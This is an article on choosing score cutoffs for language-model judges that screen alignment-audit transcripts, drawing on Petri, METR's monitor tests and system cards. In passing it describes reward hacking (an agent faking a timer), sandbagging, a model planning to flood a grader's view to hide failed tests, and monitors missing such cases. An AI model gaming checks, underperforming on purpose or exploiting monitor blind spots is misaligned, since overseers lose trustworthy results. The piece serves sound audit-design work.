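# Choosing Score Cutoffs for Language-Model Judges When Human Review Time Is Fixed

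## From judge score to human reader

An alignment audit searches for bad behaviour in an AI model, such as lying to users, disabling oversight or helping with crimes. The audit team runs the model through many simulated situations and keeps a transcript of each, which records every message, every tool call and any reasoning the model wrote down. One audit can produce thousands of transcripts, more than the team can read. A second language model, the judge, therefore scores every transcript against a written rubric, and people read only those that score at or above a chosen cutoff. These transcripts are called flags. A true case is any transcript that a careful human review would confirm as showing the bad behaviour.

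If the cutoff is too high, true cases go unread, and if it is too low, reviewers spend most of their hours on harmless transcripts or run out of time before they finish. A team can choose the cutoff based on the hours it has, the share of true cases it must catch, or a comparison of the harm from missing a case with the time it takes to read a transcript. These rules can give quite different cutoffs for the same scores, but they all use the same few measures.

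### How Petri scores a transcript

Petri is an open-source tool that automates most of such an audit. The AI developer Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and later passed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Mitchell (2026) reported the handover in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Scores from automated audits also appear in the documents that accompany a release. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 model did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Opus 5. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar approach, in which auditor agents change tasks and environments, watch how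 a model responds and adapt their next attempt to draw out misbehaviour.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the three models in each Petri run: an auditor, a target and a judge. The target is the model under test. The auditor receives a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a scenario, and writes everything the target sees, which consists of the user's messages, the system prompt and the results of tool calls. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. When the conversation ends, the judge reads the whole record, including abandoned branches. It gives a score from 1 to 10 on each dimension in a list, with a written justification that cites numbered messages.

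That list had 36 entries at launch, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists 38. Most entries name something bad the target might do, such as deceiving its user unprompted or acting to preserve itself, so a high score is a bad sign. On a few, such as "admirable", a high score is a good sign. Several grade the audit itself: whether the auditor failed to build a coherent scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, whether the setup was plausible, and whether the target realised it was in a test. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises checking these first, because the target's scores from a botched scenario are noise.

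One of the built-in seeds has the auditor play a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans. In Meridian Labs' sample judgment of such a run, the target scores 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of the evaluation. This transcript would reach a human reader with a cutoff of 6 on sycophancy, but not with a cutoff of 7 on sycophancy or 5 on concerning behaviour, so the choice of dimension matters as well as the number.

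The judge's purpose, in Anthropic's description, is to surface the most concerning transcripts for human review. Researchers sort and filter by any dimension in a viewer, open the transcripts at the top and follow the judge's citations to the messages that earned the score. Two details of this workflow can keep a transcript away from readers whatever the cutoff is:

- The judge sometimes refuses to score a transcript. Meridian Labs changed Petri so that a refusal no longer crashes the run, and the transcript stays in the log without a score. A rule of "read everything at 7 or above" then skips it, although content that makes a judge refuse is probably content a reviewer would want to see. Unscored transcripts need a reading list of their own.
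- A team can run each scenario several times. By default Petri then averages the scores, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. If five runs score 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 2.6, and a cutoff on the average passes over the one alarming run. Petri also offers the maximum in place of the mean, which suits a search for rare events better.

Without an accurate automated judge, according to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), people would have to review hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, often tens of thousands of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the pilot study at Petri's launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds with each of five auditor models on 14 target models, producing 555 transcripts per target and 7,770 in all. Anthropic's earlier audit of OpenAI's models produced thousands of simulated interactions, which the team assessed through model-written summaries and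 its own reading.

Petri's developers leave the cutoff to the user. They present the default dimensions and seeds as examples, and encourage researchers to set thresholds for their own domain and calibrate against a small set of manually reviewed transcripts before scaling up. Anthropic's documentation page *Scorer* repeats the advice for anyone who writes a new dimension, since a judge may interpret the criteria differently than the writer intended. In one part of the launch study, on whistleblowing by models inside fictional companies, Anthropic counted only the most egregious transcripts, those the judge scored 9 or 10. Anthropic used that cutoff to measure a rate, so a team that wants to find every serious case has no reason to copy it.

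A team has good reason to set the cutoff separately for each audit. Anthropic warns that the judge may miss subtle misalignment and flag benign behaviour, and that a model's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. A cutoff of 7 can still work even if a 7 means different things in different audits, as long as the team knows roughly how many transcripts in this audit score 7 or more and how many of those are true cases.

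### Four measures and a formula

For one behaviour and one cutoff, every transcript falls into one of four groups. True cases either reach the cutoff (true flags) or fall short of it (misses). Harmless transcripts either reach it (false flags) or fall short, as they should. Four ratios describe the split:

- Base rate: true cases as a share of all transcripts.
- Recall: true flags as a share of all true cases. Statisticians also call it sensitivity or the true positive rate.
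- Precision: true flags as a share of all flags.
- False positive rate: false flags as a share of all harmless transcripts.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Precision is the share of transcripts in the reviewer's pile that are actually harmful, while the false positive rate is the share of all harmless transcripts that the judge flags. Reviewers never see most of those harmless transcripts. Even with a false positive rate of only 5%, three-quarters of the pile can be false alarms.

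The ratios determine the workload. For an audit of N transcripts,

flags = N × [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

hours = flags × minutes per reading / 60

The first product inside the brackets gives the true flags and the second gives the false ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, has an equation of the same form. In it, the share of answers a judge accepts equals its sensitivity times the share of correct answers, plus its false positive rate times the share of incorrect answers.

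### An invented audit

Suppose an audit has produced 10,000 transcripts and the judge has scored each for a single behaviour. Of these, 200 are true cases, a base rate of 2%, and 9,800 are harmless. Reading one transcript takes 20 minutes. The team has 100 hours for review, enough to read 300 transcripts. Reading all 10,000 would take 3,333 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

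| Cutoff (invented audit) | True flags | False flags | All flags | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥9 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40% | 80% | 0.2% | 33 |
| ≥8 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% | 60% | 0.8% | 67 |
| ≥7 | 150 | 250 | 400 | 75% | 37.5% | 2.6% | 133 |
| ≥6 | 174 | 490 | 664 | 87% | 26% | 5.0% | 221 |
| ≥5 | 190 | 1,410 | 1,600 | 95% | 12% | 14.4% | 533 |
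| ≥3 | 198 | 4,802 | 5,000 | 99% | 4% | 49.0% | 1,667 |

The counts are cumulative, so the row for 7 includes everything that scored 8, 9 or 10. At a cutoff of 6, the formula gives 10,000 × [0.02 × 0.87 + 0.98 × 0.05] = 174 + 490 = 664 flags. Reading them at 20 minutes each takes 221 hours.

The budget of 300 readings falls between two rows of the table. A cutoff of 8 leaves a third of the review hours unused, and a cutoff of 7 exceeds them by a third, because 200 transcripts score exactly 7. Each further step down finds fewer true cases per added reading. Moving from 9 to 8 adds 100 readings and finds 40 more true cases. Moving from 8 to 7 adds 200 readings and finds 30, and moving from 6 to 5 adds 936 readings and finds 16. Two true cases score below 3, a range almost nobody would review.

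The rows form a precision–recall curve when plotted with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. The curve starts at the upper left with the strictest cutoff (40% recall, 80% precision) and descends to the lower right (99% and 4%). Reading everything would give 100% recall and 2% precision, the base rate. A judge that scored at random would give a flat line at 2%, so the curve's height above that line measures how much the judge improves on random scoring. Recall can only rise or stay level as the cutoff drops. Precision usually falls, and if it rises, some lower score has a higher share of true cases than the scores above it, which suggests that the judge has ranked them badly.

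A reading budget can be drawn on a precision-recall plot as a straight line through the origin, because precision divided by recall equals the number of true cases divided by the number of flags. For 300 readings and 200 true cases, the line is precision = ⅔ × recall, and any point on or above it fits the budget. The cutoff of 8 fits, with precision and recall both at 60%. The cutoff of 7 exceeds the budget because its recall of 75% would require at least 50% precision, and the judge's precision at that cutoff is only 37.5%.

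Accuracy, the share of transcripts that the cutoff puts on the correct side, is a poor guide for choosing a cutoff. At a cutoff of 9, the invented judge is 98.6% accurate but misses 120 of the 200 true cases. At 6, it misses only 26 but is 94.8% accurate. A judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* makes the same point in its own setting, where a judge that accepts nearly every answer looks accurate as long as most answers are correct. The paper's better test is the gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate. For the invented judge, that gap is 82 percentage points at a cutoff of 6 and 40 points at a cutoff of 9. But the gap does not measure the reading load, so reviewers cannot use it to choose a cutoff either.

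The only figures in the table that a real team would know are the total flags at each cutoff. To estimate recall, it needs transcripts that people have confirmed as true cases, and to estimate the false positive rate, it needs transcripts that people have confirmed as harmless. Calibrating on a small reviewed set, as advised, would help with the false positive rate but hardly at all with recall, because the set would contain too few true cases. A random sample of 100 transcripts from the invented audit would contain two on average, and about one such sample in eight would contain none.

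### When true cases are rarer

Now suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 transcripts are true cases, a base rate of 0.2%, and that the judge's recall and false positive rate at each cutoff stay the same. At a cutoff of 6, the judge still catches 87% of the true cases, or about 17, and flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, or 499. Precision falls from 26% to about 3%.

The judge is no worse than before. Precision fell because there are now only a tenth as many true flags, while the number of harmless transcripts, which produce the false flags, has barely changed (9,980 against 9,800). To restore a precision of 26% at the same recall, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of its current rate. The reviewer time needed to find one true case is the minutes per reading divided by precision, which comes to 76 minutes at the old base rate and almost ten hours at the new one.

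The total number of flags gives little warning of this. It drops from 664 to about 516, a fall of less than a quarter, while the true cases fall by nine-tenths. A team can solve the flags formula for the base rate, as the paper on correct and incorrect answers does for the share of correct ones:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With the original figures this gives (6.64% − 5%) / (87% − 5%) = 2%, as it should. But if the team had put the false positive rate at 6% when it was really 5%, the answer would have been 0.8%. When the base rate is low, a small error in the false positive rate causes a large relative error in the estimated base rate.

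The base rate of a behaviour in an audit depends heavily on the audit's design. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which added 70 new seeds to the library, notes that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit a given behaviour, and calls that frequency "largely arbitrary". If a team adds a hundred seeds about medical advice, the base rate of blackmail will probably fall even though the target model has not changed. A precision figure from one audit therefore does not carry over to an audit with a different mix of seeds.

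Assuming that the two error rates stay fixed is a simplification, because the judge could do better or worse as the base rate falls. Transcripts from scenarios unrelated to the behaviour are probably easy for a judge to pass, so adding them to an audit should lower the false positive rate and reduce the fall in precision. If the base rate drops because a newer target misbehaves less openly, the remaining cases are likely to be subtle ones that a judge tends to miss, and recall would fall along with precision.

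## Fixing the hours first and reading the highest scores

The capacity rule uses only the hours reviewers have and roughly how long a transcript takes to read, both of which a team knows before an audit begins. It needs no estimate of the base rate or the judge's error rates. The team divides the hours by the time per transcript, sorts the transcripts by score and reads from the top until the hours run out. In the invented audit, the team has time for 300 readings, so it reads all 200 transcripts that score 8 or more and a random 100 of the 200 that score exactly 7. If the judge refused to score any transcripts, the team also has to reserve some of the 300 readings for them.

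Under this rule, the cutoff is whatever score the team has reached when its review hours run out, which protects the team if the judge's scores drift. Suppose a new judge model scores every transcript one point higher than the old one. With a fixed cutoff of 7, the team's pile would grow from 400 transcripts to 664 although the target model has not changed, but with a quota of 300, the team would read the same transcripts as before, apart from the random draw among ties.

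The best argument for the rule is that if a higher score means a higher chance of a true case, no other way of using the same scores to pick 300 transcripts finds more true cases on average.

### Why reading from the top finds the most

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, study problems in which every alarm triggers a costly follow-up, such as an MRI scan or a transaction audit. The rare class makes up a share π₀ of all cases, and reviewers can handle at most a share b × π₀ of all cases. The aim is to achieve the highest recall within that cap. In the invented audit, π₀ is 2% and the cap is 3%, so b is 1.5.

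Their answer uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a piece of evidence is among true cases with how common it is among harmless ones. When the only evidence is the judge's score,

likelihood ratio = share of true cases with this score / share of harmless transcripts with this score

The best classifier flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratio first and continues down until the flagged share reaches the cap. This is how the invented audit looks when each score stands alone instead of in cumulative rows:

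| Score (invented audit) | Transcripts | True cases | Share that are true cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 196 |
| 8 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 33 |
| 7 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 8.6 |
| 6 | 264 | 24 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 936 | 16 | 1.7% | 0.85 |
| 3–4 | 3,400 | 8 | 0.2% | 0.12 |
| 1–2 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.02 |

If reviewers have time to read 300 transcripts, reading the 300 with the highest scores gives the highest expected number of true cases. If a list of 300 includes a transcript scoring 6 and leaves out one scoring 8, swapping them replaces a 9% chance of a true case with a 40% chance, without adding to the reading. Repeating such swaps until none helps leaves the 300 highest-scoring transcripts.

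Fraiman and Fraiman make the same argument for evidence of any kind. Write f₀(x) for how common the features x are among true cases, f₁(x) for how common they are among harmless ones, and π₁ for 1 − π₀. What a case with features x adds to recall, per unit of the cap it uses up, is

f₀(x) / (π₀ f₀(x) + π₁ f₁(x))

This quantity rises with the likelihood ratio f₀(x)/f₁(x), so the limited review time should go to the transcripts with the highest ratios first. Multiplying the quantity by π₀ gives the probability that a transcript with features x is a true case, shown in the fourth column of the table. At the score where reading stops, that column gives the marginal precision, which is the share of true cases among the next transcripts to read or drop. In the invented audit, it is 15%.

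The argument assumes that every transcript takes the same time to read. Transcripts of agents at work vary widely in length, so a team limited by hours should sort them by the probability of a true case per minute of reading. Transcripts that each take an hour to read and have a 40% chance of being a true case yield 0.4 true cases per hour on average, while those that take ten minutes and have a 15% chance yield 0.9.

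The result closely parallels the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. A statistical test of the hypothesis "this transcript is harmless" flags a transcript by rejecting that hypothesis. Statisticians cap the test's false positive rate (its size) and look for the test with the highest recall (its power). By the lemma, that test also rejects wherever the likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. Fraiman and Fraiman maximize recall too, but they cap the share of all cases flagged instead of the false positive rate. Their cap includes true flags, but the two versions lead to the same lists because lowering the threshold raises both kinds of flag together. In the invented audit, 300 readings contain 165 harmless transcripts, so the cap of 3% on flags corresponds to a false positive rate of 1.7%.

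Ties complicate this slightly. Fraiman and Fraiman can fill their cap exactly only when no large group of cases shares the likelihood ratio at the threshold, but a scale from 1 to 10 usually produces large groups. The standard remedy in testing theory is to draw at random from the tied group, as the invented team does with the cases scored 7.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so a judge can be wrong about every probability and still produce the best possible list. Squaring or halving all the scores, for example, doesn't change their order. But the theorem requires that order to match the order of the true likelihood ratios, which nobody knows. If a judge gives low scores to subtle sabotage, a team that reads from the top will spend its hours on crude cases.

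When a team's judge is finished and only the threshold is left to set, Fraiman and Fraiman show that their method reduces to sorting cases by score and cutting the list at the cap. They consider this second best. Using a simple classifier that labels each case by its nearest neighbours in the data, they found that tuning for recall under the cap caught more target cases than tuning for accuracy, at every degree of rarity they tried. An audit team could similarly compare draft rubrics by how many known cases each puts in the top 300, though nobody seems to have published such a comparison for transcript judges.

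### What happens when the budget exceeds the obvious cases

One remark in the paper is wrong, and a team that followed it would stop reading too early. Fraiman and Fraiman compare their rule with the ordinary Bayes classifier, which minimises the total share of errors and so flags a case only if it is more likely than not to be a true case. They write that the two rules coincide when this classifier flags fewer cases than the cap allows. In the invented audit, only the 100 transcripts scoring 9 or 10 are more likely than not to be true cases, and the cap is 300. A team following the remark would read those 100 and leave two-thirds of its hours unused, with a recall of 40%.

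Their own loss function rules this out. It equals one minus the probability that a case is both flagged and truly in the rare class, so a false flag doesn't raise the loss, and any further flag with some chance of being right lowers it. The best classifier therefore always fills the cap, as their main proposition requires. In their own example, with a base rate of 1% and heavily overlapping classes, the Bayes classifier flags no cases, while theirs still flags some. They are also wrong in the remark that the capped rule flags more cases than the Bayes classifier when the Bayes classifier exceeds the cap, since the capped rule then has to flag fewer. The two coincide only when the Bayes classifier flags exactly the capped number.

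Under the correct reading of the rule, the invented team reviews 200 more transcripts and finds 55 more true cases. The rule also assumes that using more of the reviewers' time has no downside as long as the total stays within the cap, which will matter below.

Their second proposition correctly states that a capped classifier makes the same decisions as a Bayes classifier that assumes a different base rate. Stopping at a likelihood ratio of 8.6, as the invented team does, amounts to assuming a base rate of about 10% instead of 2%, or equivalently to giving a miss a particular weight.

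### Counting only the flags that someone reads

A judge can have high recall on paper while most of its flags go unread. Fraiman and Fraiman therefore propose a capacity-adjusted detection rate. If the flags fit within the budget, it equals recall. If they do not, and reviewers take flags from the pile at random until their time runs out,

capacity-adjusted detection = recall × readings available / flags

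With a cutoff of 6, the invented team reads 300 of its 664 flags, so the adjusted rate is 87% × 300/664, or 39%. The rate is 56% with a cutoff of 7 and 60% with a cutoff of 8, where the team can read every flag. If the team lowers its cutoff from 8 to 7 to fill its idle hours but reads the flags in no particular order, it finds fewer true cases, because some transcripts scored 8, 9 or 10 go unread. If it instead reads the highest scores first and draws at random only among the 7s, it finds 120 + 15 = 135 true cases, or 67.5%. The difference between this rate and the 39% at a cutoff of 6 is due entirely to the reading order.

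The penalty is based on the assumption that reviewers read the flags in random order. That assumption fits a judge that answers only yes or no, or a team that divides its flags among reviewers without looking at the scores again. A team that sorts the 664 flags by score and starts at the top still gets 67.5%, so the adjusted rate is too pessimistic for that team.

Fraiman and Fraiman tested their method on 25,000 credit-card clients of a Taiwanese bank, 22% of whom defaulted. They resampled the data to make defaults rarer, between 0.5% and 5% of cases. When 2% of clients defaulted and reviews were capped at 6% of clients, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) had an adjusted detection rate of about 0.30, against 0.0016 at its default threshold. Among 10,000 clients with 200 future defaulters, that means finding about 60 of them in 600 reviews, against fewer than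 one. This 187-fold improvement mostly reflects how poorly a default threshold works for rare events. Reviewing 600 clients at random would find about 12 defaulters, so ranking clients by score found about five times as many.

### METR's test of its own monitors

For transcripts of AI agents, the closest test of the rule comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had begun using language-model judges, which it calls monitors, to look for behaviour that could spoil its evaluations, but it had no labelled transcripts to check them against. So in October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). The dataset centres on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work, and sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

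METR collected its examples of reward hacking and sandbagging differently. To find reward hacking, it searched existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", used some automated classification, and had people check every run before including it. This produced 103 examples from models that nobody had told to cheat. The search found no severe sandbagging, so METR generated 1,505 runs by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, imitate a weaker model, refuse on a pretext or solve only part of a problem. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging trivial for a monitor to detect. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite those remarks as if the model had chosen the behaviour itself. It also had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning from all the other runs, so that signs of editing would not reveal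 which runs were sandbagged.

The full dataset has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found labelled behaviour in 1,676 and none in 1,014. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless, with an estimated 6% of labels wrong, and tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

Each monitor reads a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk for context. It returns a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating) and a reason. METR measured the ranking by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case outscores a randomly chosen harmless run, with ties counting half. Random scoring would get 0.5. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Like the capacity rule, AUROC depends only on the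 order of the scores, but it averages over all cutoffs, including many that would flag more runs than any team could review.

METR's next step is more useful to a team with a fixed budget. METR estimated, from the size of its evaluations and the researcher time available in a sprint, that it could handle a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR started from the time it had and then used labelled cases to measure how much the monitors would catch, a step that teams skip when they only set a review quota.

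METR treats its 5% false positive rate as roughly the share of runs it can review, which is accurate only when hacks are rare. At a cutoff of 6, the invented judge matches METR's reward-hacking monitor, catching 87% of hacks and wrongly flagging 5% of other transcripts. It flags 6.6% of all transcripts when 2% contain hacks, but would flag 13% if 10% did. A team that limits only the false positive rate can therefore run out of review time when hacks are common, which a limit on the number of transcripts read would prevent.

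METR describes a run in which an agent had to make a small GPU program faster. The agent replaced the scoring script's clock so that elapsed time appeared a thousand times shorter, and a comment in its code openly described the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run a 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A team reading from the highest score down would reach that transcript only after reading nearly everything else. By other means, METR also found a few obvious reward hacks that the monitors in its GPT-5 evaluation had failed to flag.

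METR also found that monitors rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5, the best of them, spread its scores more than o4-mini did. Scores bunched at the ends produce ties. If 600 transcripts score 10 and the team can read only 300, it has to pick those 300 at random, as capacity-adjusted detection assumes.

METR lists many reasons not to rely on its recall figures. It had few natural examples, so the estimates are noisy, and o4-mini's AUROC could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89. The prompted sandbagging is often obvious, and a model that had learned to hide its intentions might be much harder to catch. Some sandbagging looks just like honest failure in any single transcript. METR also tested each monitor only on its own target behaviour against harmless runs. When it added runs with other kinds of bad behaviour, performance dropped, especially for reward hacking, though a reviewer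 might well want to see those "false" flags. However, METR used one untuned prompt for all monitors and expected better prompts and stronger models to fix many of the failures.

The way METR found the natural cases adds a further bias. A hack had little chance of entering the dataset if it left no odd score and none of the search terms, and the classifier missed it. A monitor would probably miss such a hack too. The 87% is recall among cases that somebody could find, so recall among all cases is likely to be lower.

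### What Anthropic discloses about its own reading

Developers who publish alignment assessments have the same problem at a larger scale, and they report few of the numbers in the capacity rule. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the manual part of the assessment covered "hundreds or thousands of transcripts" from several sources, and that experts spent over a hundred hours on the whole investigation. Reading 1,000 transcripts in exactly 100 hours would allow six minutes per transcript and leave no time for anything else, so either the experts spent well over a hundred hours or they read many of the transcripts quickly.

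The card describes three large pools of transcripts:

- Anthropic monitors most internal use of its models, including evaluation runs. With Opus 4.8 it found attempts to get around a network restriction in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. It also describes single incidents, such as a run in which the model planned to flood an automated grader's limited view with clean output until the record of failed tests dropped out of it.
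- For the review of training data, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools built on Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. In about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task.
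- The automated behavioural audit, which pairs an investigator with a judge much as Petri does, produced about 2,600 sessions per target model. Anthropic reports averages over all sessions.

For the monitoring and the training review, Anthropic does not give the score cutoff, the number of flags or the number of transcripts that people opened, so a reader cannot tell how much misbehaviour a rate such as "less than 0.01%" leaves out. If the monitoring catches half of the attempts, the true rate is twice the rate found, and if people opened only a small part of what the monitor flagged, it could be higher still. The card also states that monitoring surfaced no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception, but a reader cannot tell how much of either it could have missed. In the training review, the rating applies to a summary, so anything the summariser left out could not affect the order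 in which researchers read.

The summary of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a similar figure. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The summary does not give the number of monitored completions. For a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had a model grade them for sandbagging or refusals, according to a passage of that model's card quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A team planning its own audit would need to know how much people read as well as how much the model screened.

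In monitoring of internal use, unlike in an audit, transcripts keep arriving, so nobody can sort the whole set first. Fraiman and Fraiman suggest adapting their rule to such streams by keeping a moving average of the share flagged, raising the threshold when the average exceeds the cap and lowering it when the average falls short. They see the adjustment to a changing base rate as an advantage and leave the theory to later work. In safety monitoring, however, the adjustment can hide useful cases. If a new model starts to misbehave often, the flagged share rises, the threshold rises too, and reviewers stop seeing milder cases in the week when those would be most informative.

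### The same quota in a clean audit and a bad one

A batch audit has the same weakness. Keep the invented judge's error rates and the quota of 300 readings, and change only the number of true cases among the 10,000 transcripts:

| True cases (invented audits) | Lowest score read | True cases found | Recall | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 20 | 6 | 15 | 77% | 1% |
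| 200 | 7 | 135 | 67.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 287 | 29% | 96% |

The team spends 100 hours in every row. In the first row, it reads 300 harmless transcripts. In the last, almost every transcript it opens is still a true case when the hours run out, and it has missed 71% of all true cases. Recall is lowest in the audit with the most misbehaviour, and nothing in the rule would prompt the team to continue.

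The size of the audit has a similar effect. If the team runs twice as many scenarios and gets 20,000 transcripts with 400 true cases, it reaches its limit of 300 readings partway through the transcripts scored 8, having found 200 of the true cases. Recall drops from 67.5% to 50% because the team tested more scenarios without reading more transcripts. The rule takes the 100 hours as given, so it cannot be used to judge whether they were enough.

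Defenders of the rule can answer part of this by saying that it covers only how to spend hours, and that a team that sets its budget some other way will still do best to read from the highest scores down. Reading also gives the team evidence it lacked at the start. Once it has read 100 transcripts at a score of 7 and confirmed about 15, it has measured its marginal precision to within about seven percentage points either way. The teams in the first and last rows would see very different results long before their hours ran out. So a manager can attach conditions to the quota, such as asking for more hours if many of the last fifty transcripts are true cases and considering stopping early if none are. Stopping early needs some care, because fifty transcripts in a row will all be harmless about 8% of the time even where one in twenty is a true case. A team that adopts either condition is also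 weighing the value of a find against the time it takes to read a transcript, which goes beyond the capacity rule.

An audit that finds nothing can still be evidence that there are few true cases. In the first row, the team reads everything that scores 7 or more and some of the 6s, a range in which this judge places about three-quarters of true cases. The team needs labelled cases like METR's to estimate that share. If the judge's misses are independent, the chance that the reading would miss two true cases is about one in sixteen, and for three it is about one in sixty. But if the target model has learned one trick that the judge always scores 0, as o4-mini did with the altered clock, the top 300 would look clean even if the trick appeared a hundred times.

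## Fixing a recall target first and paying for the hours

A team can also start by deciding what share of the true cases it must find. It then picks the highest cutoff at which the judge reaches that recall and pays for the hours needed to read the flagged cases.

The best argument for this order is that the result means the same thing from one audit to the next. If the judge's error rates hold steady, recall at a given cutoff doesn't depend on how many true cases there are. For the invented judge, a target of 87% means a cutoff of 6 in a clean audit and in a terrible one, and only the hours change:

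| True cases (invented audits) | Flags at ≥6 | Hours | True cases found | Found with a quota of 300 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 516 | 172 | 17 | 15 |
| 200 | 664 | 221 | 174 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 1,320 | 440 | 870 | 287 |

Review hours rise when the target model misbehaves more, which is when a developer most needs them. If the team doubles the number of transcripts, the hours double and recall stays at 87%, whereas under the quota it fell. Outsiders can also use the recall figure to estimate the total number of cases. If a developer reports 12 confirmed cases of sabotage at 87% recall, they can expect about 14 in total.

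In exchange, the team spends 167 hours on an audit that contains no true cases, and someone has to approve a budget before anyone knows its size. Unlike the capacity rule, this approach also requires confirmed true cases to estimate the judge's recall. To show afterwards that the review met its target, the team has to do further reading below the cutoff.

### Recall targets in law and medicine

In civil litigation, each side may have to search through documents, often hundreds of thousands of them, and hand over every one relevant to the other side's request. A party may agree to find at least 80% of the relevant documents, according to *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021). The main goal of most such reviews is to reach the agreed recall as cheaply as possible.

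Systematic reviews in medicine gather all the studies on a question, and reviewers screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find them. Researchers who build software for this work often test it at 95% recall, using a measure from Cohen, Hersh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Workload in Systematic Review Preparation Using Automated Citation Classification*. Work saved over sampling compares the software with the laziest way to reach the same recall, which is to read a random 95% of everything:

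work saved = share of items left unread − (1 − recall)

At a cutoff of 5, the invented judge leaves 84% of transcripts unread at 95% recall, so the work saved is 84% − 5% = 79%. Cohen and colleagues tested 15 reviews of drug classes and found that, at 95% recall, 11 topics saved some work and three saved at least half. Later results vary just as widely, and *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* cites research that reported six- to tenfold reductions in workload and other research that reported a median improvement of 13%.

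Work saved over sampling is useful for comparing two judges at the same recall, but not for choosing the recall target. It equals the share of harmless items times the gap between recall and the false positive rate. That gap was unhelpful for choosing a cutoff earlier, and work saved over sampling has the same fault. For the invented judge, it is 80% at a cutoff of 6 and 79% at a cutoff of 5, although the cutoff of 5 requires 312 more hours of review.

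Yang and colleagues replace percentages with money. In the reviews they study, lawyers label batches of documents, a model learns from the labels, and the model picks the next batch. The lawyers can continue like this until they reach the target (one phase), or stop training at some point and read down the model's final ranking (two phases). Each phase has one price for reading a relevant document and another for an irrelevant one:

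cost = α₊ × Qₜ + α₋ × (bt − Qₜ) + β₊ × (Q − Qₜ) + β₋ × (ρₜ − Q + Qₜ)

α is the price per document in phase one and β is the price per document in phase two. A plus sign marks the price for relevant documents and a minus sign the price for irrelevant ones. The lawyers have read t batches of b documents each and found Qₜ relevant ones. To reach the target of Q relevant documents, they must read another ρₜ documents from the top of the ranking. If phase one already reaches the target, the last two terms are zero.

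Yang and colleagues mention senior associates, whom firms may want for training labels, at up to $1,000 an hour, and contract attorneys at perhaps $40. They simulated reviews with an 80% recall target on news articles and emails that people had already labelled. When all documents cost the same to read, one-phase reviews were cheapest, and *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) reports the same pattern. When reading a document in phase one cost ten times as much as in phase two, switching to the second phase cut the total cost by 36% to 47% on average, compared with one-phase reviews that chose training documents the same way.

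A language-model judge needs only a rubric, so an audit team can start almost directly in phase two. If senior researchers read a first batch to improve the rubric, that batch is phase one. The legal results suggest keeping it small and giving the rest of the review to cheaper reviewers, provided they are good enough.

Auditors can also use the formula to compare two judges at the same recall. Fixing the recall target fixes the number of true cases someone must read, so any extra time spent confirming and writing up those cases adds the same amount to every plan. The auditors therefore only need to compare the judges' false flags.

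### Language models as screeners

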